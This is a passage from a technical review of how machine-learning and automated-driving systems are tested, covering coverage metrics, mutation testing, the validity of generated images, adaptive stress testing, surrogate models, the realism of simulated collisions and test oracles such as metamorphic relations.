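| Naturalness of the images | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread over the model's possible answers | 3 | 21 |

These results are strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal, though the design may exaggerate the harm. A search with two goals often does worse on each of them, so some of the negative correlations could come from adding a second goal rather than from coverage itself. The faults were also all adversarial. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim only that coverage fails to correlate with these qualities, and they say explicitly that they don't consider it useless. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar finding by Yan and colleagues, who retrained models on tests from the fuzzer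 DeepHunter. Coverage rose without a matching rise in the models' quality, and DeepHunter was less effective than an ordinary gradient attack.

One reply was that neuron coverage is simply too crude. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which drops the on-off threshold and measures how widely the neurons in a layer vary, separately and together. For a layer $l$ with $m$ neurons whose outputs are $o_1, \dots, o_m$,

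$$\text{NLC}_l = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |\text{cov}(o_i, o_j)|$$

and the total is the sum over all layers. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, NLC outperformed the older criteria.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) objected in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC is not a proper coverage criterion. Their main argument can be shown with one neuron. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger test set cannot have exercised less of the network. Yuan and colleagues had avoided such drops by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 62.5 if the ±5 tests come first and 100 if the ±10 tests do.

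Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling standard test sets 20 times. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the lowest score was between 0.84 and 4.22 per cent below the highest, depending on the network. For the larger ImageNet collection, the gap was between 7.46 and 10.42 per cent. They also found that a network's last layer contributed over 89 per cent of the total score, so the total reflects little of the other layers. Since NLC has no maximum, testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

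They also disputed Yuan and colleagues' assumption, in evaluating NLC, that an ordinary test set must reveal more faults than a set of slightly perturbed images that the model still classifies as before. Kim and colleagues planted 101 artificial faults in a CIFAR-10 model. The ordinary tests detected 44 and the perturbed ones 46. This shows that the assumed ranking can fail, though a difference of two doesn't show that the perturbed set is better.

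The reviewers had a stake in the outcome. Kim and Yoo had helped to invent surprise adequacy, a competing measure of how far a test's neuron outputs differ from those in training, and the other three had built the tool that planted the faults. But readers can easily check the arithmetic of the variance example. The reviewers also described Yuan and colleagues' separate experiment on guiding a fuzzer as properly designed, so NLC may still be useful for steering a search, even if it is a poor measure of how complete a test set is.

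*ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that computes neuron coverage and its variants, surprise adequacy and several other measures for the same model from a common command line, which should make the measures easier to compare directly. Kao and colleagues had found that existing implementations were often missing, broken or hard to install. Their paper describes the software and reports no experiment on which measure best predicts fault finding.

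### Counting conditions and planting faults

One alternative is to measure how much of the intended use the tests cover, which doesn't require looking inside the model. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, use a measure called $k$-projection coverage. Each image carries descriptive labels such as weather and lighting, and the measure is

$$\text{coverage}_k = \frac{\text{combinations of } k \text{ conditions present in the tests}}{\text{all possible combinations of } k \text{ conditions}}$$

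For SMIRK with $k=2$, the six scenario properties allow 216 pairs of classes. The 25 published scenarios can include at most 211 of these, or 98 per cent, because they must miss at least five pairs of appearance and crossing angle. An engineer can identify the missing pairs and add scenarios that include them, which is much harder to do for a neuron that no test activates.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl add a practical reason for such measures. Measuring coverage of a network's internals again each time developers retrain it takes a lot of computation, while coverage of conditions stays the same as long as the tests do. They recommend using both kinds. However, counting conditions misses anything nobody thought to list. Byun and colleagues tried to get around this by replacing the written list with the dimensions of an autoencoder's latent space,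 and Input Distribution Coverage later took the same approach. But it may not be clear what a gap in such a space means.

Sahu and Carlan base their procedure on coverage of conditions. The tester finds missing combinations of conditions, adds images of them and checks whether the model's performance drops. They treat a drop as evidence that the new images are difficult and worth keeping. They applied this to a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track detector, and performance fell on both enlarged test sets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the procedure favours images that lower the score, and an unreadable image would also lower it. Sahu and Carlan recognise part of this problem and advise filtering suggested combinations by how likely they are in real life, since the coverage measure can require sunshine, snow and a rainbow in the same image.

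Mutation testing measures more directly whether tests can detect faults. A program plants faults to create altered versions of a model, or mutants, and runs the tests on each. A test set "kills" a mutant if it can distinguish it from the original model. Then

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants}}$$

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the ordinary tests scored 44 per cent (44/101) and the perturbed tests scored 46 per cent. Some tools, such as DeepMutation++, alter a trained network. DeepCrime instead inserts mistakes that imitate real developer errors, then trains the faulty version.

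DeepCrime's approach is more realistic but takes more computation, because every mutant must be trained. Training is partly random, so two runs of the same correct program can produce networks that give different answers. A single different answer is therefore weak evidence of a planted fault, which is why researchers have proposed a statistical definition of killing a mutant.

Riccio and Tonella report that generators guided by mutation exposed more real deep learning faults than generators guided by neuron coverage or model confidence. Some of the evidence comes from their own earlier work, but it measures real faults, which is more relevant than the count of adversarial examples used in most coverage studies. A high mutation score shows only that the tests would catch the kinds of mistake someone deliberately introduced, not that they represent real driving conditions.

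### Valid and invalid inputs

Ordinary software can reject meaningless input, as when a square-root function for real numbers raises an error on receiving −4. A network trained to classify animals will instead return the name of an animal for a photograph of a car. Riccio and Tonella call a generated input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. Safety testing also requires that the input could occur in the intended use. Their study doesn't measure this, and they note that an altered picture of a dog can look very unrealistic and still be recognisable.

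Riccio and Tonella compared five generators on three tasks: classifying handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and everyday objects (ImageNet). Each generator produced 100 altered images of the digit 5 for each digit task and 20 altered images of pizza for ImageNet. The model under test gave every altered image a class different from its original label. Then 220 crowd workers judged the images, two workers to each image, by choosing a class or saying that the image showed nothing from the task. Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the two workers disagreed about validity.

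Each cell below gives the percentage of images that were valid, followed by the percentage of valid images that kept their original label.

| Generator | How it alters images | Digits | House numbers | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels, strongly | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, slightly | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | Latent space | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
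| Feature Perturbations | Inside the generative network | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Curves | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not run |

The tools generated invalid inputs for different reasons. DeepXplore's brightness change turned some digits almost entirely white or black. Sinvad can move to parts of the latent space that decode to an incoherent patchwork. Feature Perturbations avoids some of this by staying within the range of values seen in training. DeepJanus works well when curves can describe the images accurately, as they can for handwritten digits. But it turned the house numbers into black-and-white outlines, many of which people could not read.

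Label changes were the bigger problem for house numbers. On average, only 38 per cent of the valid images still showed a 5. Sinvad's images mostly looked like real house numbers but had become other numbers, such as a clear 1. The exact percentages may not hold for other tasks, because each task used only one starting class and the pizza results come from 20 images per generator.

Automatic checks are meant to reduce the human effort. Riccio and Tonella tested two, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train an autoencoder on the same data as the model under test and measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs a new image. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data. SelfOracle sets its error threshold from the reconstruction errors on training images, while DAIV also needs a set of deliberately unsuitable images, such as images of clothing when the task is to recognize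 digits.

These checks agreed with people on 78 per cent of images, averaged over the tasks. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, which seems generous. Most of the images were valid, so a rule that accepted every image would have agreed on about 88 per cent by the same averaging. On DeepXplore's digits, DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 images that people found valid and accepted all 18 that they found invalid. The rejected digits often had slightly grey backgrounds, which people ignore but the training set never contains. On ImageNet, both checks accepted every image, including Sinvad's patchworks, because an autoencoder trained on such varied photographs can rebuild almost any texture.

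Later work has built similar checks into the generation process. According to Guo and colleagues, Input Distribution Coverage (2023) uses a detector of out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data) to remove irrelevant images before it measures coverage. If that detector also relies on low-level image features, it may have the same weakness. Riccio and Tonella suggest also training the checks on slightly noisy images and adding information from people about what images mean. Even a perfect validity check would accept a 5 that has turned into a readable 1, so the label needs a separate check.

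### From an invalid input to a false failure

Sinvad's results on house numbers show how this affects test evidence. The generator reported 100 misclassifications. The two workers agreed about the validity of 74 images and judged 67 of those valid, but only about six still showed a 5. A report of "100 failures" would therefore have contained firm evidence of about six, though a few of the 26 disputed images may have been real errors too. Retraining the model on all 100 images with the label "5" would teach it to read some 1s as 5s.

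The same can happen with SMIRK's detector. Suppose a program adds fog to labelled images and in a share $e$ of them the fog hides the pedestrian completely. The reference box is still there, the detector draws nothing, and the test records a miss. If the detector misses a share $m$ of the pedestrians who remain visible, then

$$\text{share of reported misses that are false} = \frac{e}{e + (1-e)\,m}$$

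With $e$ at 1 per cent and $m$ at the permitted 7 per cent, about 13 per cent of the reported misses are false. If the developers improve the detector until $m$ is 0.1 per cent, the share of false misses rises to 91 per cent, even though the generator hasn't changed. Riccio and Tonella also found in an earlier study that failures generated for a high-quality model were more likely to be invalid than those generated for a poor one. A search for failures can make this worse, since hiding the pedestrian is an easy way to produce a miss.

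No camera-based detector could find a pedestrian who is hidden in the test image, so the result should not count towards the detector's miss rate. It should be recorded as evidence of the camera's limits and the need for radar, because the hidden pedestrian is still a danger on the road.

Label changes can also produce false passes. If a generator turns a 5 into a 6 and the model still answers "5", the model is wrong but the test passes. Riccio and Tonella examined only inputs that the generators had reported as errors, so their percentages don't measure how often this happens. To find out, people would also have to check a sample of the passed tests.

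## How are test scenarios generated for a system that acts over time?

Testers have to judge a braking or driving system over several seconds, because a single error may be harmless but a series of small ones can cause a crash. According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, if glare makes the camera miss the car ahead in one frame, the software that tracks objects between frames will very likely fill the gap. Steering errors, however, can add up. A car travelling at 70 km/h and pointing one degree off its lane drifts sideways by about a third of a metre each second. After three uncorrected seconds it is about a metre off course, and its camera records the road from a position that the training data may not include.

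Recorded footage is a poor test of a driving system that acts over time, because it shows what followed from the original driver's actions. If the system brakes earlier than the driver did, the rest of the footage no longer applies. Other road users also react to the car, so a pedestrian who sees it slow down may decide to cross. Testers therefore use a simulator and supply a scenario, which consists of a starting situation and a rule for how everyone else behaves while the car responds.

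If a test run takes one minute, one computer can complete 1,440 a day. A pedestrian who can speed up, slow down or keep the same pace at each of 20 time steps can behave in about 3.5 billion ways, and testing them all on that computer would take more than 6,000 years. Most of these runs would end without a collision, so testers need a way to find the few that would end in one.

### The tester as the learning agent

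Adaptive stress testing treats the search for a failure as a sequence of decisions. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe the general method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* and apply it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions. The tester is a learning agent that controls the disturbances, meaning everything uncertain in the surroundings, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other people. The system under test is part of the agent's environment and reacts as it normally would.

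Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour:

| Part of the decision problem | In the crossing scenario |
|---|---|
| State | Position and velocity of each pedestrian relative to the car |
| Action | Each pedestrian's acceleration in two directions, plus errors in the car's measurements of their position and velocity |
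| Reward | A penalty for unusual actions, and a very large penalty if the run ends without a collision |
| End condition | A collision, or the time limit |

The agent can work without information about how the car makes its decisions, and even without access to the state. Because ACAS X came as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, Lee and colleagues had the agent choose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the list of seeds used so far can stand in for the state, and anyone can replay a failure from its seeds.

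### Why the reward includes likelihood

A tester with full control over other road users can nearly always cause a crash. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. Such a crash reveals little about the system under test, so they look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state, the search maximises

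$$\prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in a failure}$$

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards and doesn't multiply them, so the reward uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to a failure. The agent can use $d$ to determine which of two harmless runs came closer to a crash.

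Suppose the agent has found three runs of three steps each, with made-up probabilities:

| Run | Step probabilities | Probability of the run | Total reward, $R_E = 0$ | Total reward, $R_E = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks normally, car stops 3 m short | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Pedestrian hurries, sensor misjudges the speed, collision | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.012 | −4.4 | 95.6 |
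| Pedestrian leaps in front of the car, collision | 0.9, 0.9, 0.0001 | 0.000081 | −9.4 | 90.6 |

With a bonus of 100, the run with the hurrying pedestrian scores highest. That collision is about 150 times as likely as the leap, and an engineer can act on it by working on the speed estimate. Without the likelihood term, both collisions would score exactly 100, and the search could return either. The bonus has to be large because without it, as the $R_E = 0$ column shows, the run in which nothing goes wrong scores highest.

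The result also depends on which behaviour is assumed to be likely. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians hold their course on average, with normally distributed deviations, but acknowledge that real behaviour may depend on the car's position and the pedestrian's attention. They also replaced $\log p$ with $-\log(1+M)$, where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, roughly the number of standard deviations between a disturbance and the expected one.

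This substitute can change which failure scores best. Under a normal distribution, a disturbance lowers the log-likelihood by $M^2/2$, so ten disturbances of one standard deviation lower it by 5 and a single disturbance of ten standard deviations lowers it by 50. The substitute penalties are 6.9 and 2.4 respectively, which reverses the ranking. The search may therefore return one sudden, extreme movement when a series of small ones is far more likely under the pedestrian model.

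### The crossing experiment

Koren and colleagues compared two ways of solving the decision problem. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible action sequences, completes each one at random and runs more simulations on the branches that score well. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the next action from the current state. The car under test was a simple driving model that did not react to pedestrians until they were in the road. In this table, a call is one time step of the simulator, and a reward closer to zero means the disturbances were less unusual.

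| Scenario | Calls, tree search | Calls, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian near the lane | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian 2 m further back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians from opposite sides | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Both methods found collisions in all three scenarios, and deep learning found the ones with better rewards. Koren and colleagues state that deep learning needed less than 1 per cent of the calls that tree search did, but in the middle scenario it needed 43 per cent. They had also multiplied the average for tree search by 100, to represent the number of runs needed for confidence in the result, and they describe no such adjustment for deep learning. A single tree search took about 18,500 calls on average to reach a collision in the middle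 scenario, compared with 800,000 for deep learning. Even without the multiplication, deep learning needed fewer calls in the other two scenarios, by factors of about 6 and 16. The table has no entry for plain random sampling, the simplest alternative, so it doesn't show how much either method improves on it.

The reward of −1.7 is the most useful number for a safety engineer because it means the pedestrian did almost nothing unusual. They walked off the kerb at a normal pace, and the car hit them because it did not respond to them until they reached the road. Koren and colleagues recommend extending the car's sensing range beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian had to turn towards the car, and the penalties were much larger.

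### Getting the search to a failure

The likelihood term can also stop the agent from finding any failure. Likely actions get a better reward at every step, whereas the bonus comes only after a crash, which the agent may never have seen. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that the agent may then learn to take only likely actions. The miss distance normally prevents this, but for some systems nobody can define a good one. They instead use Go-Explore, an algorithm that records the states it has reached, returns to promising ones and explores from there. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, it found failures without using the distance between car and pedestrian, in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

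A distance reward can teach an agent to drive close to the car under test without hitting it, as happened in the left-turn experiment by Giamattei and colleagues. *Dynasto* (2026) combines a distance reward with a bonus for certain collisions. Its agent controls one other vehicle on a two-lane highway and receives more reward as the gap shrinks below a safe threshold, but it gets the final bonus only if the collision meets formal criteria for a plausible and safety-relevant failure. If those criteria rule out ramming the car from behind, the agent should gain little from doing it.

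Many-objective search looks for violations of several safety requirements at once, so the tester doesn't need a separate search for each. The evidence for this approach is weak so far, because the many-objective tester MORLOT did no better than random generation in the fairer comparison described earlier.

Almost every moment in ordinary traffic is uneventful, and an agent learns nothing about crashes from it. Dense reinforcement learning removes these uneventful states from the training data and joins up the critical ones. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used it to train an agent that decided when surrounding vehicles should make a dangerous manoeuvre and otherwise left them to drive normally. The researchers then drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles, and reported that the evaluation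 was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic. This speed-up is for estimating a crash rate, which also requires a correction for how often the agent provoked danger, so it isn't comparable with a count of failures found.

Language models can use information that a numerical reward leaves out. *From Failures to Fixes* (2025) describes a system that runs a driving model over a set of test routes and logs events, such as running a red light at a certain position. A language model then looks for patterns in the logged failures and recommends further scenarios that resemble them. The log shows whether the car ran a red light or took a wrong turn, which a score of −40 for the run would not. But the log doesn't record why the car missed the light, so the language model's explanation, such as glare, a lorry in the way or a planning fault, is a guess that only further simulation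 can check.

### Predicting first and simulating second

A surrogate model is a cheap learned approximation that predicts the outcome of an expensive test. Surrogate-assisted search usually works as a loop:

1. Simulate a first batch of scenarios and record a graded outcome for each, such as the smallest gap between car and pedestrian.
2. Train the surrogate to predict that outcome from the scenario's settings.
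3. Generate many new scenarios and predict their outcomes.
4. Simulate the ones that look dangerous or uncertain.
5. Add the results to the training data, retrain and repeat from step 3.

The surrogate can use only what the tester knows before the run. This limits the use of existing methods that predict test outcomes in order to skip tests. In the lane-keeping study *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026), for example, the best predictions also used the car's recorded behaviour.

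Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, gives a rule for when to trust the surrogate. Let $F$ be the predicted outcome, scaled so that positive values are passes, and $e$ the surrogate's margin of error. The tester skips the simulation if

$$F - e > 0$$

because the test would then pass even if the prediction were off by the full margin. With a margin of 0.6 m, for example, a predicted gap of 1.5 m needs no simulation. A predicted gap of 0.4 m does, since the true value could lie anywhere from −0.2 to 1.0 m.

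If the surrogate wrongly predicts a failure, one simulator run corrects the mistake. But if it wrongly rules out a failure, nobody simulates that scenario, the failure never enters the training data, and retraining may leave the mistake in place. The margin $e$ offers limited protection because the tester has to estimate it from simulated scenarios. These come mostly from regions that looked dangerous, and the surrogate's error may be larger elsewhere.

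Surrogates also depend on similar scenarios having similar outcomes, which driving systems do not guarantee. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked eight openly available autopilots to see whether one that passes a hard test also passes easier versions of it, and whether one that completes a manoeuvre can also complete it from intermediate points along the way. Most of the autopilots did not meet these conditions. A surrogate trained on the hard tests could therefore predict a safe outcome for an easier scenario in which the car crashes.

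One safeguard is to simulate a random sample of the scenarios that the surrogate ruled out. Suppose it rules out 9,000 of 10,000 candidates. Simulating the other 1,000 at a minute each takes about 17 hours, compared with a week for all 10,000, and 300 random checks add five hours. If all 300 pass, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the ruled-out scenarios are failures. That still allows for up to about 90 missed failures, which could be more than the search found.

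*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes DriveFI, a tool that injects faults, such as a corrupted value inside the driving software, into two industrial driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu. DriveFI uses a probabilistic model to pick the combinations of fault and traffic situation that are most likely to endanger the car. It found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while random injection over several weeks found none.

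This is a very large difference against a fair baseline, and it is plausible because a random fault usually has to coincide with a dangerous moment to do harm. A corrupted speed reading on an empty road, for example, usually does none. The result concerns a different kind of failure from the others in this section. DriveFI looks for faults that the driving system can't tolerate, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for situations that the system handles badly when its software and computer are working as designed.

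Targeted search doesn't always beat random testing. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) shows by example that neither method is better in general. The result depends on whether the search targets the situations in which the system fails. Suppose half of all situations involve a junction, the system fails in 2 per cent of those and in none of the others, and the tester has time for 100 runs. Random testing has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. Using all the runs on junctions raises that chance to 87 per cent, and using them all elsewhere lowers it to zero.

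### Do simulated collisions resemble real ones?

A search can only find failures that the simulator can produce, and some of those may not occur on a real road. In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi compared 1,049 simulated collisions with 282 real ones. The simulated collisions come from DeepScenario, an open data set generated with random search, greedy search and reinforcement learning for the Apollo driving system on a map of San Francisco. The real ones come from reports that companies testing automated vehicles must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Song and colleagues started with 603 reports and excluded those in which a person was driving and older ones that were hard to read.

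They compared weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision. Some of the shares differ greatly:

| Share of collisions (per cent) | California | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 86.5 | 50.8 |
| Rain | 5.0 | 49.2 |
| Dark, with street lights | 32.6 | 49.6 |
| Unusual road condition, such as roadworks | 3.2 | 0 |
| Rear-end collision | 63.5 | 41.4 |
| Sideswipe | 17.4 | 34.6 |
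| Vehicle hits pedestrian | 0.4 | 10.1 |

DeepScenario used only two kinds of weather and two kinds of lighting, in equal parts. The nearly even split of collisions between rain (516) and clear weather (533) is therefore weak evidence about real roads. If the search covered both equally, the simulated rain probably did little to the car's sensors or tyres. DeepScenario's first author told Song and colleagues that the simulator had noticeable gaps. It offered no snow, and vehicles sometimes flew into the air after a collision.

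Song and colleagues also measured how far each simulated collision was from the nearest real one. They counted each combination of attributes once, which left 24 simulated combinations, of which 17 had an exact match in the Californian reports. On this basis they judge the two sets similar. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeepScenario contains all 24 possible combinations of two kinds of weather, two kinds of lighting and the six collision types that occurred. Any generator that produced each combination at least once would have received the same score, even if its vehicles moved strangely.

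The study shows that the mix of conditions differs, but not whether the collisions themselves are realistic. Answering that would require data on speeds, positions and manoeuvres, which Song and colleagues recommend adding. A different mix isn't necessarily a defect in a set of tests. The Californian reports contain one collision with a pedestrian and DeepScenario has 106, which helps an engineer who wants to study such collisions. The difference becomes a problem when somebody calculates a failure rate from the number of failures found.

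### Could the car have avoided it?

Many of the collisions that automated testers report are not the fault of the car under test. Li and colleagues gathered these figures from other papers:

| How the other vehicles behaved | Collisions | Attributed to the other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer, which adapts them to the car's movements | 192 | 151 (79%) |
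| DriveFuzz, which fixes their paths in advance | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving benchmark | 104 | 25 (24%) |
| Policies learned by reinforcement learning | 256 to 290 | 5.9% to 36.7% |

Different researchers made these judgements for different driving systems, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. It does show that a raw count of collisions can be misleading, since only 41 of AV-Fuzzer's 192 collisions remain as possible failures of the car.

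Koren and colleagues had the same problem with their pedestrian crossing. They blamed the pedestrian in two of the three scenarios and concluded that the car's designer could learn nothing from those collisions. They propose counting only collisions that are the car's fault, which would require a formal model of blame.

However, blame is too narrow a criterion for a safety test. A pedestrian who runs into the road may be at fault, but a car that has time to stop should still stop. Zhang, Tao and colleagues hold that a driving system must tolerate some misbehaviour by others, though they concede that the limit is vague because nobody knows how to define a system's operating conditions completely. SMIRK's braking requirement also makes no exception for careless pedestrians.

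Avoidability is easier to establish than blame in simple cases, because it depends mainly on physics. A car at speed $v$ that reacts after $\tau$ seconds and then brakes at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, with an assumed reaction time of half a second and braking of 8 m/s², that is about 33 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead and the car hits them, the system has failed. At 20 metres no braking system with these limits could have prevented the collision.

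No such formula can determine whether a collision in traffic with several vehicles was avoidable, because the car could also swerve or speed up. A tester can instead run a second driving system through the same scenario. If it gets through safely, the collision was avoidable. If it also crashes, the collision may still have been avoidable, because the second system may be no better than the first. Lee and colleagues use a similar comparison in their differential version of adaptive stress testing, which runs two simulations in parallel and searches for the most likely disturbances under which the system under test fails and a baseline does not. They designed it to find weaknesses in a new version of a system, but when both runs have the same disturbances, the baseline run also shows how the failure could have been avoided.

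Li and colleagues prefer to prevent the problem by restricting the scenarios. The other vehicles obey the traffic rules and have priority, and the car under test starts with enough room to give way, so any collision is its own failure. This makes the verdict clear, but it excludes drivers who run red lights and pedestrians who cross without looking, both of which a car has to cope with on real roads.

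A scenario can also be too easy to show anything. Li and colleagues describe a car that merges onto a main road while another vehicle approaches at the same speed. If the two start at distances $x_e$ and $x_a$ from the merging point, and the danger zone extends $d$ metres either side of it, they can collide at constant speed only if

$$|x_e - x_a| \le 2d$$

If $d$ is 5 metres and the difference is more than 10 metres, the car passes the test even if it ignores the other vehicle. In a useful scenario, the car would crash if it did nothing but has at least one safe response.

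Scenarios with no safe response can still be worth running if the tester changes the pass criterion. When the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, SMIRK can't avoid the collision, but under the same assumptions braking would cut the speed at impact from 70 to about 53 km/h. If the test only measured whether a collision occurred, a system that brakes and a system that does nothing would both fail.

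## How can a program decide whether a test passed?

Generated tests rarely include a criterion for passing. When a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of SMIRK, the simulator can record the speed at impact, but somebody still has to decide which speeds count as a pass. A test that uses a generated image can be harder to judge, because there may be no record of whether the image shows a pedestrian or where the pedestrian is.

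Software engineers call the difficulty of deciding whether a test passed the *oracle problem*. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker called programs "non-testable" if their correct output is unknown or impractical to work out. Trained models fit this description well. Engineers train a pedestrian detector, for example, because no ordinary program can find every pedestrian. For such cases Weyuker described the pseudo-oracle, a separately written program whose output testers compare with the original program's output on the same input.

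A survey by Barr and colleagues of research from 1978 to 2012 divides oracles into four types. As Fontes and Gay summarise them, people specify some oracles, programs derive others from material such as earlier runs, some rely on implicit properties of programs, and some need a person to judge each result. The implicit type can catch a crash, which is a bad sign in almost any program, but it is of little use here because a detector that overlooks a pedestrian keeps running. It returns an empty list of boxes, which is also the right answer for an empty road.

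### Inherited labels and physical rules

The cheapest automatic oracle is the label of the image that the generator started from. It gives wrong verdicts when the change to the image also changes the right answer, as with the house numbers that turned into other digits. With a detector, the mistake can be less obvious. Suppose a program shifts an image sideways by $s$ pixels but forgets to shift the reference box, which is $w$ pixels wide. A perfect detection then scores

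$$\text{IoU} = \frac{w - s}{w + s}$$

With a shift of 10 pixels, a nearby pedestrian 60 pixels wide scores 0.71 and passes, while a distant one 20 pixels wide scores 0.33 and fails. The report would make the detector look weak at long range, although the only fault is in the test program.

In a simulator, the oracle is usually a rule about physical quantities. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked whether a car stayed in its lane, kept its distance from other vehicles and from fixed objects, and reached its destination in time. For each requirement, a program computed a number, such as the smallest gap between two vehicles, and compared it with a threshold. They took the thresholds from earlier studies, which often set them at zero.

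A distance threshold of zero is easy to defend as a definition of a collision, but it poorly defines safe driving, because a car that misses a cyclist by five centimetres passes the test. Somebody has to justify any larger threshold. A fixed distance also ignores speed. A car two metres from a pedestrian has 1.4 seconds before contact if it is closing at 5 km/h, but only a tenth of a second at 70 km/h. Dividing the gap by the closing speed corrects for this, though the tester still has to choose how many seconds are enough.

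The measurements behind a rule can be wrong too. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, report a known problem with collision detection in version 0.9.15 of CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. Testers therefore need to check the simulator's measurements as well as the car's driving.

### A fog rule for the pedestrian detector

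Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen proposed in 1998, works without a known right answer because it compares two outputs of the same program. The relationship that should hold between them is called a metamorphic relation. For a program that computes sines, one example is $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x$. A program that violates this relation must contain an error, even if nobody knows the correct value of either sine. Satisfying the relation doesn't prove that a program is correct, because a program that returns zero for every input also satisfies it.

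SMIRK's stated operating conditions are limited to clear daylight. Suppose its makers wanted to extend them to light fog. A sensible relation is that adding light fog must not remove a clearly visible pedestrian. If $D(x)$ is the set of boxes that the detector draws on image $x$, and $x_\beta$ is the same image with fog of density $\beta$, the program checks that

$$\text{for every } b \in D(x) \text{ there is a } b' \in D(x_\beta) \text{ with } \text{IoU}(b, b') \ge 0.5$$

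This compares the detector's boxes with each other, so it needs no reference box. It does need a limit on the fog. Fog scatters light, and the contrast of an object at distance $d$ falls to $e^{-\beta d}$ of its value in clear air. For a pedestrian 40 metres away, a density of 0.01 per metre leaves 67 per cent of the contrast, and a density of 0.1 leaves under 2 per cent. Three invented cases show what can happen:

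| Pedestrian at 40 m | Clear image | Foggy image | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 67% of contrast left | Box | No box | Fail | Yes, a person could still see the adult |
| Adult, 2% of contrast left | Box | No box | Fail | No, nobody could see the adult |
| Child, 67% of contrast left | No box | No box | Pass | No, the detector missed the child twice |

The tester can fairly easily prevent the false alarm in the second row by applying the relation only where, say, at least 20 per cent of the contrast remains. At 40 metres, that means a fog density of up to 0.04. SMIRK's simulator records the distance, so a program can check this condition. The 20 per cent threshold is a judgement, but the tester can base it on an experiment in which people look at foggy images and report when they stop seeing the pedestrian.

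Limiting the fog or making more foggy versions would not expose the miss in the third row, because the relation can only reveal inconsistency and the detector was consistently wrong. The program can catch this miss only if the clear image has a label, by first checking the detector's output against it.

A broken relation also doesn't show which of the two outputs is wrong. If the detector mistakes a signpost for a person in the clear image and correctly ignores it in the fog, the program reports a failure in the foggy image. The detector's error was in the clear image, so an engineer who responded by adding foggy training images would be addressing the wrong problem.

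### When two models make the same mistake

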